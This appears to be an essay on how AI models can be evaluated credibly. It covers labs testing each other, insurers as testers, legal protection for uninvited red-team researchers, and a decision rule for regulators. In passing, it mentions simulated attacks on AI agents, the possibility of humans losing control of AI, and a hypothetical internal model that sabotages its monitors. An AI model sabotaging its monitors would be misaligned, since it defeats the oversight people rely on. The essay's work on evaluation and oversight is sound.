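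OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal agreement in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the talks, and the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn relayed the terms. The agreement would have been legally binding, but it would have covered only models already on sale, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) repeats a podcast's account that the companies abandoned the agreement for unknown reasons.

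Ehsan describes two plausible obstacles. A tester learns where its rival's model is weak and could train its own model on that model's answers. And if a company released a model after a rival's written warning, people harmed by the model could use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who proposed something similar, said the liability "would be enormous". That risk is awkward for the companies, but it helps everyone else because it gives companies a reason to heed the warnings. A law that required all large developers to take part would at least stop the first volunteer from bearing these risks alone.

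Two companies that test each other also have an incentive to be lenient. It would be safer for at least three developers to test in a circle, with A testing B, B testing C and C testing A, in an order drawn by lot. An outside body should collect all the reports before any company sees the others' findings. Critics of the industry should be able to add tests, since developers have little reason to look for faults they all share.

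### Testers who pay for failures

Insurers have a stake too, but it often gives them a reason to find the truth. In 1893, insurers worried about the electric lighting at Chicago's World's Fair brought in William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector. The next year, with insurers' support, he opened a laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Insurers lost money when bad wiring caused a fire in a building they covered, so they wanted to know which products were dangerous.

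Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' subsidy, which moved UL towards the issuer-pays model used by credit rating agencies. But insurers and building inspectors still relied on UL's mark, and a series of fires from an approved product would have been hard to hide.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers founded in 1959, shows how thoroughly such a body can test. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, earned one of the top two ratings. Carmakers strengthened their designs, and in 2016 the institute checked whether they had also protected passengers. It ran the test on the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned the top rating for the driver's side, and only one did equally well. A tester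 with no reason to care about injuries might have stopped after the first good scores.

AI insurance is much newer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched in 2025, combines a standard for AI agents with regular testing and insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained coverage in early 2026 after thousands of simulated attacks on its agents. Armilla, another start-up, assesses models before arranging insurance against their poor performance. These audits suit failures that happen often enough for insurers to price, such as a customer service agent promising refunds it shouldn't.

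Buyers should ask who pays the claims. If an audit firm earns a commission on each policy and a separate insurer covers the losses, the firm gains from approving more customers. An insurer can also refuse to cover AI instead of evaluating its risk. Since January 2026, standard American policy forms have let insurers exclude generative AI harms from general liability coverage.

Policy limits also weaken an insurer's incentive to test for catastrophic risks. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and its developer has $50 million of insurance. The insurer's expected loss is $50,000 a year, while society's is $10 million. A $500,000 test that halved the risk would save society $5 million a year but save the insurer only $25,000, so the insurer would not pay for it.

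Insurers also have little reason to price harm that nobody can trace to a particular model, such as propaganda or crimes committed anonymously with a downloaded model. They have equally little reason to price harm that victims don't know they have suffered, such as unfair rejection by a hiring system. Policies commonly exclude war, and if humans lost control of AI, nobody would be left to file a claim. An insurer's approval should therefore count only for the harms and amounts the policy covers.

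### Protecting uninvited researchers

A researcher who tests a released model without an invitation doesn't have to sign an access contract. This matters because Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). But a researcher who tries to make a model misbehave may break the company's terms of service, and the company can close the account or sue.

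Even a weak lawsuit can be expensive. In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on X. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, but by then the group had spent months defending itself.

American protections for researchers mostly concern computer security. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests a model for racial bias. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law should explicitly protect research on bias, discrimination and other harmful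 outputs. Geiger also said that advocates need real examples of research that legal risks have discouraged. Without them, it is hard to tell how much useful research has been lost.

Earlier that year, Shayne Longpre and colleagues had asked AI companies for two kinds of "safe harbour": promises not to sue good-faith researchers and not to suspend their accounts. Companies reasonably worry that criminals would claim to be researchers when caught, so protection should depend on what people do. To qualify, a researcher could register a project with a university beforehand, avoid harming real people, report dangerous flaws privately, and then wait up to 90 days before publishing.

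The law should also specify who receives those reports. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, pointed out at the same workshop that a flaw in a model can affect every company that builds on it, and that researchers don't know whom to tell. A public office could take the report and alert all the affected companies.

Uninvited researchers have their own interests, such as getting attention, but others can repeat their tests on the same model. However, these researchers cannot test a model that its developer uses only internally. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore wants embedded evaluation and wider access for independent researchers to complement each other.

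### A rule for choosing

A regulator or buyer should write down the exact claim it needs to check, then ask these questions in order:

1. **Can outsiders test the claim on a released model?** If so, protect their right to do it, and rely on the result once two groups with different interests have found the same thing.
2. **If the evidence is private, can someone who would gain from the opposite finding see it and prove what it shows?** If so, let both sides make their case to a panel that neither has chosen.
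3. **Would the tester lose its own money if the claim were false?** If so, rely on its test for losses within that amount.
4. **Has someone with a conflict reported something against their own interest?** If so, take the admission seriously, but don't rely on the reassuring parts of the same report.

If every answer is no, the regulator or buyer should say publicly that no trustworthy evaluation is available. Suppose a developer claims that a model it uses only internally would never sabotage its monitors. The public cannot test the model, rivals cannot see the logs, and no insurer covers the worst outcome. The only outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to return, and the developer has redacted the main evidence. The evaluator may well be right that the model is safe, but nobody else has a good way to check.

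Such a statement leaves open whether the model is dangerous, so the decision has to follow a default set in advance, such as keeping the model away from critical systems or having a hospital run its own trial first. A strict default also gives the developer a reason to reveal more, as a suspicious regulator does in Milgrom and Roberts's model. The statement should name the missing evidence and who holds it, so the developer knows what it would have to show to get a different decision.
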